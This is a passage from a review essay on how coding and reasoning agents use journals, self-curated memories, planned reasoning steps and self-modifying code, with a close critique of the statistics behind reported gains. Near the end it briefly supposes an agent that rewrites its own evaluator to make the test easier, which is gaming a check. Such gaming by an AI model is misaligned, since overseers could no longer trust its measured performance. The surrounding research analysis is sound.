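| Message board, filled | +3.1 | −21.5 | +12.5 | −8.6 |
| Both, empty | +52.1 | −21.9 | +27.2 | +0.1 |
| Both, filled | +14.6 | −15.2 | +29.1 | +5.2 |

Across all the exercises, the filled journal was the best setup for both models, and having both tools always raised the cost. On the hard exercises, the empty message board was best for Sonnet 3.7 and the filled journal was best for Sonnet 4, each costing about 40% less than the baseline. Reed and colleagues conclude that the tools are most valuable when a problem is near the limit of what the model can do, and that their overhead outweighs the benefit on easy problems.

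Sonnet 4's reported cost fell by more than its token counts can explain. Over all the exercises with a filled journal, it wrote 0.6% fewer output tokens and stored 8.3% fewer tokens of context, but reread 5.4% more. At fixed prices per token, these changes can't add up to the 9.0% saving in cost. On the hard exercises, each kind of token fell by between 21% and 27%, while the reported cost fell by 40%. The cost figures may include some work that the token counts leave out.

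### Regression to the mean

The hard exercises were those that had been expensive for the baseline agent, and the same baseline runs then served as the comparison. This is a problem because the average cost of three runs depends partly on luck.

Suppose two exercises each cost 40 cents on average, with or without a journal. In the baseline runs, one happens to cost 30 cents and the other 50, so only the second looks hard. Agents with a journal will tend to spend about 40 cents on that second exercise, so the journal appears to save 20% even though it does nothing, an effect called regression to the mean.

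The size of the effect depends on how much luck there is. Let μ be the average baseline cost of all the exercises, h the average for those selected as hard, and R the share of the variation between exercises that reflects lasting differences in cost. In a simple linear model, new runs of the hard exercises without any tools should cost about

μ + R(h − μ).

For Sonnet 4, μ is $0.267 and h is $0.805, so a useless journal would appear to save this much:

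| Share of variation due to luck (1 − R) | Expected cost of new runs | Apparent saving |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.75 | 7% |
| 20% | $0.70 | 13% |
| 40% | $0.59 | 27% |
| 60% | $0.48 | 40% |

To explain the whole saving, luck would have to account for 60% of the variation, which is probably more than it does. Two exercises, bowling and an interpreter for the programming language Forth, were on the hard list for both models, so their high cost is probably not just luck.

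Sonnet 4's two most expensive exercises weren't on the list for Sonnet 3.7, the weaker model. Judging from the published percentiles, a single baseline run on one of them cost about $2.67, more than a quarter of the total for all 12 baseline runs on hard exercises. Leaving out the most expensive run from each arm reduces the filled journal's saving from 40% to about 33%.

Other research suggests that such expensive runs are common. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including these two, try to fix 500 real software bugs four times each. For the same model and bug, the most expensive run typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest. Cost also varied the most between runs on the most expensive bugs. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that the spread in cost grows almost in proportion to the average cost. Luck therefore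 has the largest effect on the expensive exercises, which are the ones most likely to end up on a hard list.

Reed and colleagues also tried a stricter cutoff for hard exercises, one standard deviation above the mean. Sonnet 4's saving with the filled journal rose to 63.9%, which they take as further evidence that the tools help most on the hardest problems. Regression to the mean would also produce a rise, because a stricter cutoff selects exercises with worse luck. Only two exercises, with five or six runs per arm, passed this cutoff for Sonnet 4.

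On exercises outside the hard list, the filled journal instead raised costs by roughly 10% for Sonnet 3.7 and 8% for Sonnet 4 (calculated from the averages). This could be the overhead of using a journal on easy problems. But this group would also include exercises that the baseline had solved cheaply by luck, which would look more expensive in every other arm.

A fairer test would choose the hard exercises from one set of baseline runs and compare the tools with a second set. Without that, the results for all 34 exercises are the most trustworthy, since nobody selected those exercises by cost. Across them, the filled journal saved 7.8% and 9.0%. If a run typically differs from its exercise's average cost by a third, as the bug-fixing data suggest, the difference between two arms has a standard error of about 6%. Each saving could therefore be chance, although it is mildly encouraging that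 costs fell for both models.

Individual examples are even weaker evidence. One agent planned a debt-tracking program in its journal and finished for $0.25, while the baseline spent $0.46. That difference is within the usual range for two runs of the same agent. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) compared agents on tidy and messy versions of the same code, with ten runs of each task on each version. Even with that many runs, results for single tasks ranged from 47% fewer input tokens on the tidy code to 44% more.

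### Notes on the same problems

The second pass is a little like Reflexion, except that the first agent chose what to write and the second chose whether to look.

An agent in this pass could find a complete solution to its exercise, as happened with the zebra puzzle. Before starting the bowling-scoring exercise, another agent searched the journal and found an entry on a program that had passed all 31 tests. The entry explained the solution's structure and the common mistakes. The baseline agents had no record of any earlier attempt, so part of the saving comes from the problem having been solved before.

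That is useful if a company's agents often run into the same bug, but it doesn't show that the notes would help with a new problem, because Reed and colleagues didn't test the filled databases on other exercises. Designers who want agents to learn across tasks often engineer the memory more carefully.

The empty databases avoid this problem because the agents hadn't yet attempted the exercise. With an empty journal, Sonnet 4 read no entries on the hard exercises, yet its costs were 30.9% lower. This is the experiment's best evidence that writing alone can help, but regression to the mean affects this figure too.

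### Repairs and a second round in August

A fault in the testing software spoiled about 35 attempts, which Reed and colleagues reran. Sonnet 3.7's saving on hard exercises with an empty journal then fell from 41.5% to 15.5%. They argue that the corrected results are conservative, because some of the new runs had fewer earlier notes to draw on. That may rule out a bias in favour of the tools, but if replacing a few runs can move a result by 26 points, the other figures for hard exercises are uncertain too.

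In August 2025, a month after the main experiment, they ran follow-up tests. Anthropic's systems had changed in the meantime, and the baseline agents now used nearly twice as many tokens. These are the changes in cost that they report for both months, in percent:

| Model and arm | July, hard exercises | August |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7, empty message board | −39.4 | −12 |
| Sonnet 3.7, filled journal | −27.8 | −14 |
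| Sonnet 4, filled journal | −40.0 | −2 |
| Sonnet 4, both tools, filled | +5.2 | −20 |

Reed and colleagues present this as evidence that the benefits are robust, since the tools still saved money. They suggest that having both tools became worthwhile for Sonnet 4 because the changes had made its work harder.

The results look less stable than that. Sonnet 4's filled journal was its best arm in July but saved almost nothing in August, when its best arm was one that had been among its worst. Each model's July winner was the best of six arms, so some probably won by luck, and their advantage would then shrink in a repeat test. The change in Anthropic's systems makes it hard to say how much of the shrinkage comes from luck.

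The paper describes its estimates as associative and doesn't claim causation. It also acknowledges that the experiment covered only coding and two models from one company. To compare free with prescribed reflection, the most useful addition would have been an agent given the same journal and told to write an entry after every failed test.

### Later tests of optional and required reflection

The nearest thing to a replication comes from Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Is in the Interface*. They gave coding agents 65 real software bugs, with ten attempts at each, and compared six sets of tools in three models. Two of the sets added an optional place to write:

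- A scratchpad accepted any text and returned a confirmation. It worked much like Anthropic's "think" tool.
- A hypothesis tracker let the agent record a possible cause of the bug, its confidence in that cause, and whether the cause had turned out to be right.

The baseline agent had only a command line. All the agents solved about the same share of bugs. The table shows pass^5, the measure of consistency from τ-bench, in percent.

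| Model | Command line only | With scratchpad | With hypothesis tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 4.6 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 29.0 | 26.8 | 28.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.6 | 27.9 | 31.5 |

The scratchpad made all three models slightly less consistent. Xu and colleagues compared the scratchpad entries with the reasoning of agents that had no scratchpad and found that much of the wording was nearly the same. The agents were mostly writing down what they would have written anyway. They also seldom used the hypothesis tracker to compare explanations, recording one hypothesis or none in most attempts.

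This counts against the idea that giving an agent a place to write is enough to improve its work, but it doesn't test Botboard directly. Neither tool let agents search old notes or carry anything to another task, and Xu and colleagues limit their conclusion to simple tools of this kind. The bugs were also much harder than the Python exercises, which left agents plenty of room to solve more of them.

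*Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) includes the kind of prescribed arm that Botboard lacked. It compares an agent on GPT-5.4 that worked in its own way with one that had instructions to research, plan, implement and then verify. Both attempted 80 tasks at a computer's command line, at three levels of reasoning effort:

| Effort | Tasks only the instructed agent solved | Tasks only the free agent solved | Change in cost with instructions |
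|---|---|---|---|
| Low | accuracy unchanged | accuracy unchanged | +56% |
| Medium | 8 | 4 | +6% |
| High | 5 | 2 | −7% |

The differences in the number of tasks solved are small enough to be due to chance. At low effort, the instructions clearly increased cost without raising accuracy. The free agent could have called up the same instructions at any time, but it never did in the 1,125 recorded runs of the main experiment. An agent may never look at good advice if reading it is optional. The Botboard agents did use their tools, perhaps because their prompt was almost entirely about them.

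Prescribed reflection may matter more in long projects. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026), agents studied how another AI system plans its actions. When the researchers removed both a supervisor that kept agents from changing direction too soon and a required step called Meta Reflection, the share of expected findings that the agents recovered fell from 75.8% to 57.9%. Without them, agents tended to pile up similar observations instead of building on their earlier discoveries. The researchers did only three runs without the two mechanisms, and because they removed both at once, it is impossible to tell how much the reflection contributed.

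### Agents without a task

The Botboard agents had exercises to finish, which limited what they could usefully write about. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) studied agents with no task. The prompt described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and let it do what it wanted. The agent could write to a memory and message a human operator. The scaffold called the model ten times in a row, each time showing it what it had written before.

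Szeider ran six models three times each and sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. In the first pattern, the agent gave itself a project. In one such run, o3 designed an ant-inspired algorithm in which a "negative pheromone" marks paths to avoid, then wrote code for it and looked for bugs, although it couldn't run the code.

In the second pattern, the agent experimented on itself. One Gemini agent predicted that it would start its next cycle by messaging the operator about predictability. Instead, it started by reading its own notes, then wrote a new plan to predict only the general type of action.

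The third pattern was philosophical writing about the agent's own nature. A Claude Opus agent started with the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship stays the same after someone replaces every plank, and applied it to its own identity. The patterns depended strongly on the model:

| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
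| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Szeider attributes these habits to training and doesn't take them as evidence of self-awareness. The amount of reflection also differed, with Claude Sonnet 4 writing about 35,800 characters of structured reflection and planning per run and o3 about 500. But o3 saved more text to its memory than Sonnet did.

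Three runs per model are too few to establish a fixed character. Szeider also used temperatures between 0 and 0.2, which make repeated runs more alike, although Grok followed a different pattern each time even at 0. The operator also influenced some runs. The Claude agents sent about eight messages per run, and in one Opus run the operator's remark about being mortal led to a discussion of how limits create meaning.

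The agents weren't entirely free in how they reflected, either. Szeider describes loops of reflection and planning as emerging spontaneously in every run, but the scaffold passed each cycle's output to the next through a "reflection and plan" template, so the model chose what to reflect on but not whether or when to reflect.

Other agents do very little when left alone. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) placed ten models in simulated public offices, such as a hospital planning its staffing or a city dividing a budget. The files contained real work, such as overdue reviews and gaps in the records. With open-ended prompts like "Do what you want", the agents opened the records in 96.9% of runs, but in 80.3% they wrote no files and carried on until they ran out of turns or time. When the researchers asked for a short summary of the files, 86% of runs produced something, but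 only half of the agents read the records first.

Many of these models were small, which may partly explain why they did less than Szeider's agents. But both studies included Claude Sonnet 4, and in the offices it produced a document or set itself a task in only about a third of the open-ended runs. Agents probably do much more when they are told to explore and the scaffold repeatedly prompts them for a next step than when they are only given files.

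A model's habits can also vary between longer runs. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), 13 agents running Claude Opus 4.7 spent 30 hours on a simulated island, keeping their notes and programs from one hour to the next. They began in identical conditions but took up different activities.

When agents are free to reflect as they like, how they do it depends more on the choice of model. In the Botboard experiment, Sonnet 4 wrote 2.7 posts per hard exercise and read 0.41, while Sonnet 3.7 wrote 1.75 and read 1.3. Over all the exercises, an empty message board made Sonnet 4 23.2% more expensive and Sonnet 3.7 slightly cheaper. A company that switched from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 without changing anything else could find that the board now raised its costs instead of slightly lowering them. Reflexion would at least have kept the timing of the reflections and the number stored the same for both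 models.

A model's habits may also be hard to predict from a test in a different setting. Kozachek and Srivastava compared their offices with an almost empty workspace. The models that produced the most in one generally produced the most in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.79, where 1 means the same order. The correlation was only 0.19 for how often they read the available records before acting. So a designer who wants to know whether an agent will consult its old notes would have to test it with those notes in place.

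## Agents that rewrite their own notes and reasoning procedures

The Botboard agents could write, search and read journal entries but had no command for revising them. Other systems let a model rewrite its whole memory, choose its reasoning steps, or edit the program that runs it. People still decide some things in advance in these systems, usually when the rewriting happens and how to judge the result.

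### A cheatsheet that the model maintains

Reflexion starts each new task with an empty memory. Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, carry the memory over from one question to the next. If xᵢ is the current question and Mᵢ the current memory, the model first writes an answer yᵢ. The same model then acts as a curator, with a different prompt, and writes the next memory:

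yᵢ = Gen(xᵢ, Mᵢ)

Mᵢ₊₁ = Cur(Mᵢ, xᵢ, yᵢ)

The curator can add, correct or delete anything in the memory. It has no answer key, so it has to judge whether the model's answer was right. In a second version, the scaffold first looks up the three most similar earlier questions and the model's answers to them, and the curator revises the memory before the model answers the new question.

The best-known result is for the Game of 24, in which the model must use arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. Given 7, 7, 8 and 11, for example, it can answer 8 × (7 + 7 − 11). GPT-4o's score rose from 10% to 99%. Early in the series of puzzles, it wrote a Python program that tries every combination, saved the program in its memory, and reused it for later puzzles.

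The 10% comes from a short prompt that only asks for an answer. Suzgun and colleagues also ran a fairer baseline, with the same detailed prompt as the cheatsheet but an empty memory. That prompt encourages the model to write and run Python. In another comparison, the scaffold pasted in similar earlier questions and answers without any curation. Scores are in percent:

| Test and model | Short prompt | Empty memory | Pasted answers | Cheatsheet | Cheatsheet with lookup |
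|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME maths 2020–24, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.7 | 30.1 | 39.1 | 38.4 | 40.6 |
| AIME maths 2020–24, GPT-4o | 9.8 | 24.1 | 24.1 | 20.3 | 24.8 |
| GPQA Diamond, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.6 | 60.1 | 63.6 | 61.1 | 68.7 |
| GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o | 57.1 | 57.1 | 55.1 | 58.1 | 57.1 |
| Game of 24, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.0 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Game of 24, GPT-4o | 10.0 | 19.0 | 6.0 | 93.0 | 99.0 |
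| Balancing equations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44.8 | 56.4 | 60.4 | 100 | 97.8 |
| Balancing equations, GPT-4o | 50.0 | 88.0 | 100 | 100 | 99.2 |

Claude's AIME score rose by 34 points, but 23 of those came from the detailed prompt, and most of the rest came from pasting in old answers. GPT-4o's notes hardly improved its AIME score. The large gains came on the two puzzles where one program solves every question, and they depended on the model saving that program. Claude saved one for the equations but kept working through the Game of 24 by hand, and its score on that puzzle stayed at 14%.

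Weaker models benefited less. On the 2024 AIME, GPT-4o-mini did worse with either version of the cheatsheet than with the short prompt. Suzgun and colleagues explain that such a model solves few problems, so its memory fills with flawed strategies. The reasoning models R1 and o1 also had small, inconsistent gains. The researchers attribute this to the models' long, wordy solutions, which make poor notes.

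The notes also increase token use. On the 2024 AIME, Claude averaged 494 tokens with an empty memory and 1,831 with the first version of the cheatsheet, which raised its score from 36.7% to 50.0%. A majority vote over three answers with an empty memory would use about 1,500 tokens, and it scored 33.3%. The notes therefore did better than voting with roughly similar token use, but the exam has only 30 questions and the difference is five of them.

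### How free rewriting can destroy a memory

To update the cheatsheet, the model has to write the whole thing out again. Suzgun and colleagues noticed that it sometimes wrote a short placeholder for its old notes instead of copying them, which lowered the quality of the memory.

In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Qizheng Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) report a much worse case, which they call context collapse. They ran Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to operate simulated apps, such as those for email and files. After 60 steps, the memory had grown to 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model rewrote the memory, shrinking it to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no memory.

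This single case makes the cheatsheet look worse than it was overall. Dynamic Cheatsheet still raised a ReAct agent's average across AppWorld's four scores from 42.4 to 51.9.

Their own method, ACE, limits how the model can change its memory. It works like this:

1. The agent attempts a task and marks which of its notes were useful or misleading.
2. The same model, prompted as a "Reflector", draws lessons from the attempt, in up to five rounds.
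3. Prompted as a "Curator", it turns the lessons into a few short new entries.
4. Ordinary code adds the entries to the memory and removes near-duplicates. Each entry has an identifier and counts of how often it has helped or done harm.

The model never has to reproduce the old notes, so it can't lose them by leaving them out.

To test this, Qizheng Zhang and colleagues ran ACE with and without the itemised updates, using DeepSeek-V3.1. On AppWorld's standard tasks, the average score was 53.3 with no memory, 56.9 when the model rewrote the memory in full, and 70.3 with itemised updates. The restriction accounts for 13 of the 17 points gained. This is one of the few direct comparisons between freer and more prescribed reflection, and the prescribed form did clearly better. But ACE restricts the model only slightly. The model still decides what the lessons say, and mainly loses the ability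 to erase the rest of the memory while recording them.

The separate reflection step mattered less. On all of AppWorld, ACE averaged 59.4 with several passes through the training tasks and 56.8 with one. Removing the Reflector from the single-pass version lowered the average to 55.1. On the standard tasks, the average rose from 61.3 with one round of reflection to 67.6 with five, then fell to 65.2 with ten.

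ACE's published lead over Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld, 59.5 to 51.9, is partly due to the notes from training tasks that ACE had when the test began. When ACE started with an empty memory, as Dynamic Cheatsheet did, it averaged 56.1.

### Notes are only as good as the feedback

In AppWorld, the agent finds out whether its code ran, so it can learn without an answer key. Many tasks don't provide this kind of feedback. Qizheng Zhang and colleagues tested both methods on two sets of financial questions. In FiNER, the model labels items in company reports with one of 139 categories, and in Formula, it does financial calculations. The table shows percent accuracy when the model updates its notes after each question.

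| Method | FiNER | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 70.7 | 67.5 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, no answer key | 68.3 | 62.5 |
| ACE, no answer key | 67.3 | 78.5 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, with answer key | 74.2 | 69.5 |
| ACE, with answer key | 76.7 | 76.5 |

Without the true answers, both methods made the model worse at labelling, apparently because the model wrote down wrong lessons and then followed them. Huang and colleagues found the same weakness when models reviewed their own answers without an oracle, but here a bad note also affects later questions.

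Occasional bad notes did little harm in another FiNER test, in which the researchers had the Reflector write deliberately harmful lessons. Accuracy was 78.3% without these lessons, 76.1% when the Reflector wrote them at every fifth step, and 66.7% when it wrote them at every step.

Long notes also make each task more expensive to run, though the cost rises less than the token count. An agent with ACE's notes read about 366,000 tokens per AppWorld task, compared with 172,000 for plain ReAct. Most of the extra text is the same every time, so it qualifies for the discount on cached input, which cut ACE's input cost by 83% in a test with GPT-5.1. ACE's notes are also cheaper to update than a memory the model rewrites in full. On FiNER, a complete run cost $2.90 with ACE and $17.70 with Dynamic Cheatsheet.

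*Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) lets the procedure for keeping notes evolve along with the notes. It treats ACE's sequence of attempting, reflecting and curating as one of many possible procedures.

### Choosing reasoning steps from a menu

A model can also write the procedure for its reasoning. Zhou, Pujara and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Discover*, started with 39 short descriptions of ways to think, such as breaking a problem into smaller parts, questioning its assumptions, or looking for a simpler version. For each type of task, the model sees a few sample questions without answers and does three things:

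1. It selects the descriptions that seem useful.
2. It adapts them to the task. For arithmetic, "break the problem into sub-problems" might become "calculate each arithmetic operation in order".
3. It assembles them into a plan, laid out as a form with blanks to fill in.

The model then fills in this form for every question of that type.

The comparison arms were a direct answer, chain-of-thought prompting without examples, and a prompt to make a plan and then carry it out. The researchers used three benchmarks: BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 varied reasoning tasks; Thinking for Doing, where the model has to work out what people know or want before choosing an action; and 200 competition problems from MATH. Scores are in percent:

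| Model and method | BIG-Bench Hard | Thinking for Doing | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-L, direct answer | 56 | 30 | 45 |
| PaLM 2-L, chain of thought | 60 | 40 | 42 |
| PaLM 2-L, plan first | 61 | 42 | 49 |
| PaLM 2-L, SELF-DISCOVER | 67 | 69 | 50.5 |
| GPT-4, direct answer | 58 | 51 | 70.5 |
| GPT-4, chain of thought | 75 | 52 | 71 |
| GPT-4, plan first | 73 | 53 | 70 |
| GPT-4, SELF-DISCOVER | 81 | 85 | 73 |

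Asking GPT-4 to plan in its own way was no better than chain-of-thought prompting, so the benefit of SELF-DISCOVER seems to come from its menu of reasoning modules, the adaptation of those modules to the task, or the form that makes the model complete every step. On the Thinking for Doing benchmark, SELF-DISCOVER also beat an earlier method that used a reasoning structure designed by human experts.

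In one example of how a plan can help, the question gives a list of drawing commands and asks what shape they make. With chain-of-thought prompting, the model wrongly concluded that the lines didn't form a closed shape and answered "kite". Following its SELF-DISCOVER plan, the model listed the start and end of each line and checked whether the path was continuous. It found that the last line returned to the starting point, counted seven corners and correctly answered "heptagon".

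A plan is less useful when the hard part is carrying it out. On MATH, human experts judged 87.5% of PaLM 2-L's plans to be correct, and about three-quarters of the failures were calculation errors. This matches Sprague and colleagues' finding that a program usually does the calculation better than a model working through it.

SELF-DISCOVER takes little compute, because it needs only three extra model calls for each type of task and then one call per question, though with a longer prompt and answer. MATH is an exception, since the model wrote a new plan for every problem. Zhou, Pujara and colleagues also report that SELF-DISCOVER is more accurate than a vote over ten chains of thought, but they compared the two on only two tasks.

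In SELF-DISCOVER, people still wrote the menu, the three steps and a sample plan from another task. The model writes its own plan but then has to follow it, even if a particular question calls for something else. It therefore controls the form of its reasoning, but not whether or when to reason.

A model can use a plan that another model wrote. Llama 2 70B wrote poor plans, but on a set of ambiguous sentences it scored 52% with GPT-4's plan and 42% with chain-of-thought prompting. This was prescribed reflection for Llama, because GPT-4 wrote the plan.

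### A model that programs new agents

A menu limits the model to ideas that people have already had. Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, instead had a model write whole agents as Python programs, which can in principle express any procedure. Their method, Meta Agent Search, starts with an archive of hand-designed agents, including chain-of-thought prompting and Self-Refine. It then repeats these steps 25 or 30 times:

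1. A "meta agent", GPT-4, reads the archive, describes an idea for a new agent and writes the program. It reviews the design twice to make sure it is new.
2. The scaffold tests the program on validation questions, with GPT-3.5 as the model inside the new agent. If the program crashes, the meta agent has up to five chances to fix it.
3. The scaffold adds the program and its score to the archive.

*Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) calls this general pattern "sample-evaluate-iterate". Hu and colleagues report these scores on separate test questions, for reading comprehension, multilingual school maths, a broad exam and graduate-level science. The reading scores measure overlap with the correct answer, and the others are percentages of correct answers.

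| Agent | Reading | Maths | Broad exam | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 64.2 | 28.0 | 65.4 | 29.2 |
| Vote over five chains of thought | 64.4 | 28.2 | 65.9 | 30.5 |
| Self-Refine | 59.2 | 27.5 | 63.5 | 31.6 |
| Best hand-designed agent on each test | 65.8 | 39.0 | 65.9 | 31.6 |
| Meta Agent Search | 79.4 | 53.4 | 69.6 | 34.6 |
| Meta Agent Search, empty archive | 73.9 | 67.5 | 68.5 | 32.7 |

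The gains in reading and maths are large, but those on the other two tests are small enough to be due to chance. In maths, the search did best when it started without any human designs. Hu and colleagues suspect that this led the meta agent to explore more widely. DeepSeek had a similar reason for not showing R1-Zero human solutions.

The new agents also used more computation than the ones they beat. In one, which the meta agent named "Multi-Step Peer Review Agent", four experts answer a science question, three critics review each answer, each expert revises, and a final call picks an answer. This takes 4 + 12 + 4 + 1 = 21 calls to the model, compared with one for a chain of thought and five for the vote. Extra calls alone probably don't explain the maths result, since voting over five answers added almost nothing, but Hu and colleagues didn't compare the methods using equal amounts of computation.

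The meta agent could have invented almost anything, but this program combines the familiar steps of chain-of-thought reasoning, criticism, revision and a final decision. Every question goes through the same critics in the same order, whether it needs them or not. A model that is free to design an agent can still give it little control over its own reflection.

Not all of the designs worked well with other models. For ARC, a set of puzzles about patterns in coloured grids, Hu and colleagues took the three best agents they had found with GPT-3.5 and ran them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One scored 48.3%, but the other two scored 39.7% and 38.7%, about the same as Self-Refine's 39.3%. The best agent for GPT-3.5 used an elaborate feedback system, while the stronger models did better with simpler feedback and more revision. The researchers had picked the three agents by their scores on the test questions,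 which makes the agents' lead with GPT-3.5 look somewhat larger than it was.

A search cost about $500 on ARC and about $300 on the other tests, mostly to test candidate agents. That cost makes sense only if people use the resulting agent many times. People set the search procedure, the evaluator and the meta agent in advance, and the meta agent did not improve even when it designed better agents.

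### A coding agent that edits its own code

In the *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Jenny Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the agent modifies itself. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change on a benchmark instead.

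They started with a simple coding agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which could run commands and edit files. Each round goes as follows:

1. The scaffold picks an agent from an archive of all working versions so far. It favours agents with high scores and few descendants, but any agent has some chance.
2. The chosen agent studies the logs of its own attempts at the benchmark and proposes one new feature.
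3. It adds the feature to a copy of its own code.
4. The scaffold tests the new agent on 10 tasks, and on more if it does well. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks in the test, compared with 20.0% for the original. In a separate run on Polyglot, the benchmark behind the Botboard exercises, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search. The same agent scored only 30.7% on the full benchmark. The original agent scored about the same on both sets, so the 50 tasks weren't easier overall. The search had probably picked an agent that scored well on those tasks by luck or was too closely adapted to them. The SWE-bench result may also be too high, because it too comes from tasks used to choose the best agent.

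The improvements did carry over to other models and tasks:

| Test | Original agent (%) | Evolved agent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| Polyglot, agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2 | 28.9 |
| SWE-bench, agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0 | 24.5 |

The agent evolved on SWE-bench did almost as well on Polyglot as the agent evolved on Polyglot, so most of its gains weren't specific to one benchmark.

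Many of the changes had little to do with reflection. For example, the agent gave itself a better editing tool that could show selected lines of a file and replace a piece of text without rewriting the whole file. Other changes resemble methods that people had already designed. The agent changed itself to make several attempts and have a model choose the best, and to consider earlier attempts when making new ones. Jenny Zhang and colleagues don't measure how much each change contributed. An agent that makes several attempts costs more to run than the original.

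### Removing self-modification and the archive

Two further experiments tested which parts of the method are necessary. In the first, the original agent wrote every modification, so improved agents never modified themselves. This setup closely follows Meta Agent Search. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off, and the full method did better on both benchmarks. The result supports the idea that an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at improving itself.

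In the second, there was no archive, and the latest working version always modified itself. This also did worse, because one bad change made every later improvement harder. With the archive, the search could recover. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, so a rule that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

The first experiment supports giving the agent more control, but the second shows the value of something outside its control. People wrote the rules for keeping the archive and picking parents, and the agent couldn't change these rules, the underlying model or the benchmark. A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and Jenny Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the agent would have kept improving in a longer run.

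All the agents ran in a sandbox with time limits. A change that raises a coding score could also make an agent less safe in ways the benchmark doesn't measure, and repeated rounds of changes could make the problem worse. No sign of harmful behaviour was found in these runs.

### Successors that can change how they improve

The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two later systems. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. Live-SWE-Agent skips the long search beforehand and changes its own scaffold, especially its tools, while working on a software problem. This is closer to self-directed reflection in the ordinary sense, because the agent can respond to its current task.

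*Hyperagents* (2026) addresses a limit of the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rests on the assumption that a better coder is also better at modifying itself. That assumption is reasonable for coding agents, since self-modification is a coding task, but an agent that improves at poetry may be no better at editing its own program. A hyperagent is a single program that contains both the part that does the task and the part that modifies the program, and it can edit both. It can therefore change how it generates later changes, which *Hyperagents* calls "metacognitive self-modification".

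*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) groups hyperagents with the earlier Gödel Agent, which rewrites its own code while it runs, as systems that can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. The paper credits these systems with improvements in several domains.

### Does lasting improvement need metacognition?

Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking. Liu and van der Schaar argue that an agent can't keep improving unless it has metacognition of its own, and they divide this into three parts:

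- **Knowledge:** assessing its own abilities, the task and the available ways of learning.
- **Planning:** deciding what to learn and how.
- **Evaluation:** looking back on what it learned in order to learn better next time.

They find that existing agents mostly leave all three to the kind of fixed procedure that they expect to fail.

The strongest support for letting agents revise their own procedures comes from the Darwin Gödel Machine, where progress soon slowed when a fixed agent made the changes. The ARC results also fit, since the feedback system that suited GPT-3.5 wasn't the best one for stronger models. An agent that could revise its own procedure might have noticed this.

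The evidence is mixed on whether models can identify useful strategies. With SELF-DISCOVER, models chose useful strategies after seeing only a few unlabelled questions. But when Claude was given a cheatsheet and encouraged to write Python, it worked through 100 rounds of the Game of 24 without settling on a program that would have solved them all.

Evaluation is the hardest part to delegate to the agent. On FiNER, models that had to judge their own answers filled their notes with bad advice. Meta Agent Search and the Darwin Gödel Machine avoided this by using benchmarks with known answers or tests, which the agents could not change. An agent that could also rewrite its evaluator might improve its score by making the test easier.

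ACE is evidence against the broader claim that fixed procedures hold agents back. Its largest gain came from using a fixed rule instead of letting the model rewrite its notes freely. The rule did better because it protected what the model had already learned. Liu and van der Schaar allow for this, since they ask how people and agents should share metacognitive work and don't argue that the agent should do all of it.

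None of these experiments lasted long enough to test whether improvement can continue indefinitely. Meta Agent Search ran for at most 30 rounds and the Darwin Gödel Machine for 80. A better test would give one group of hyperagents a fixed procedure for modifying themselves, let another group edit its own procedure, and run both on the same budget until neither improved further.
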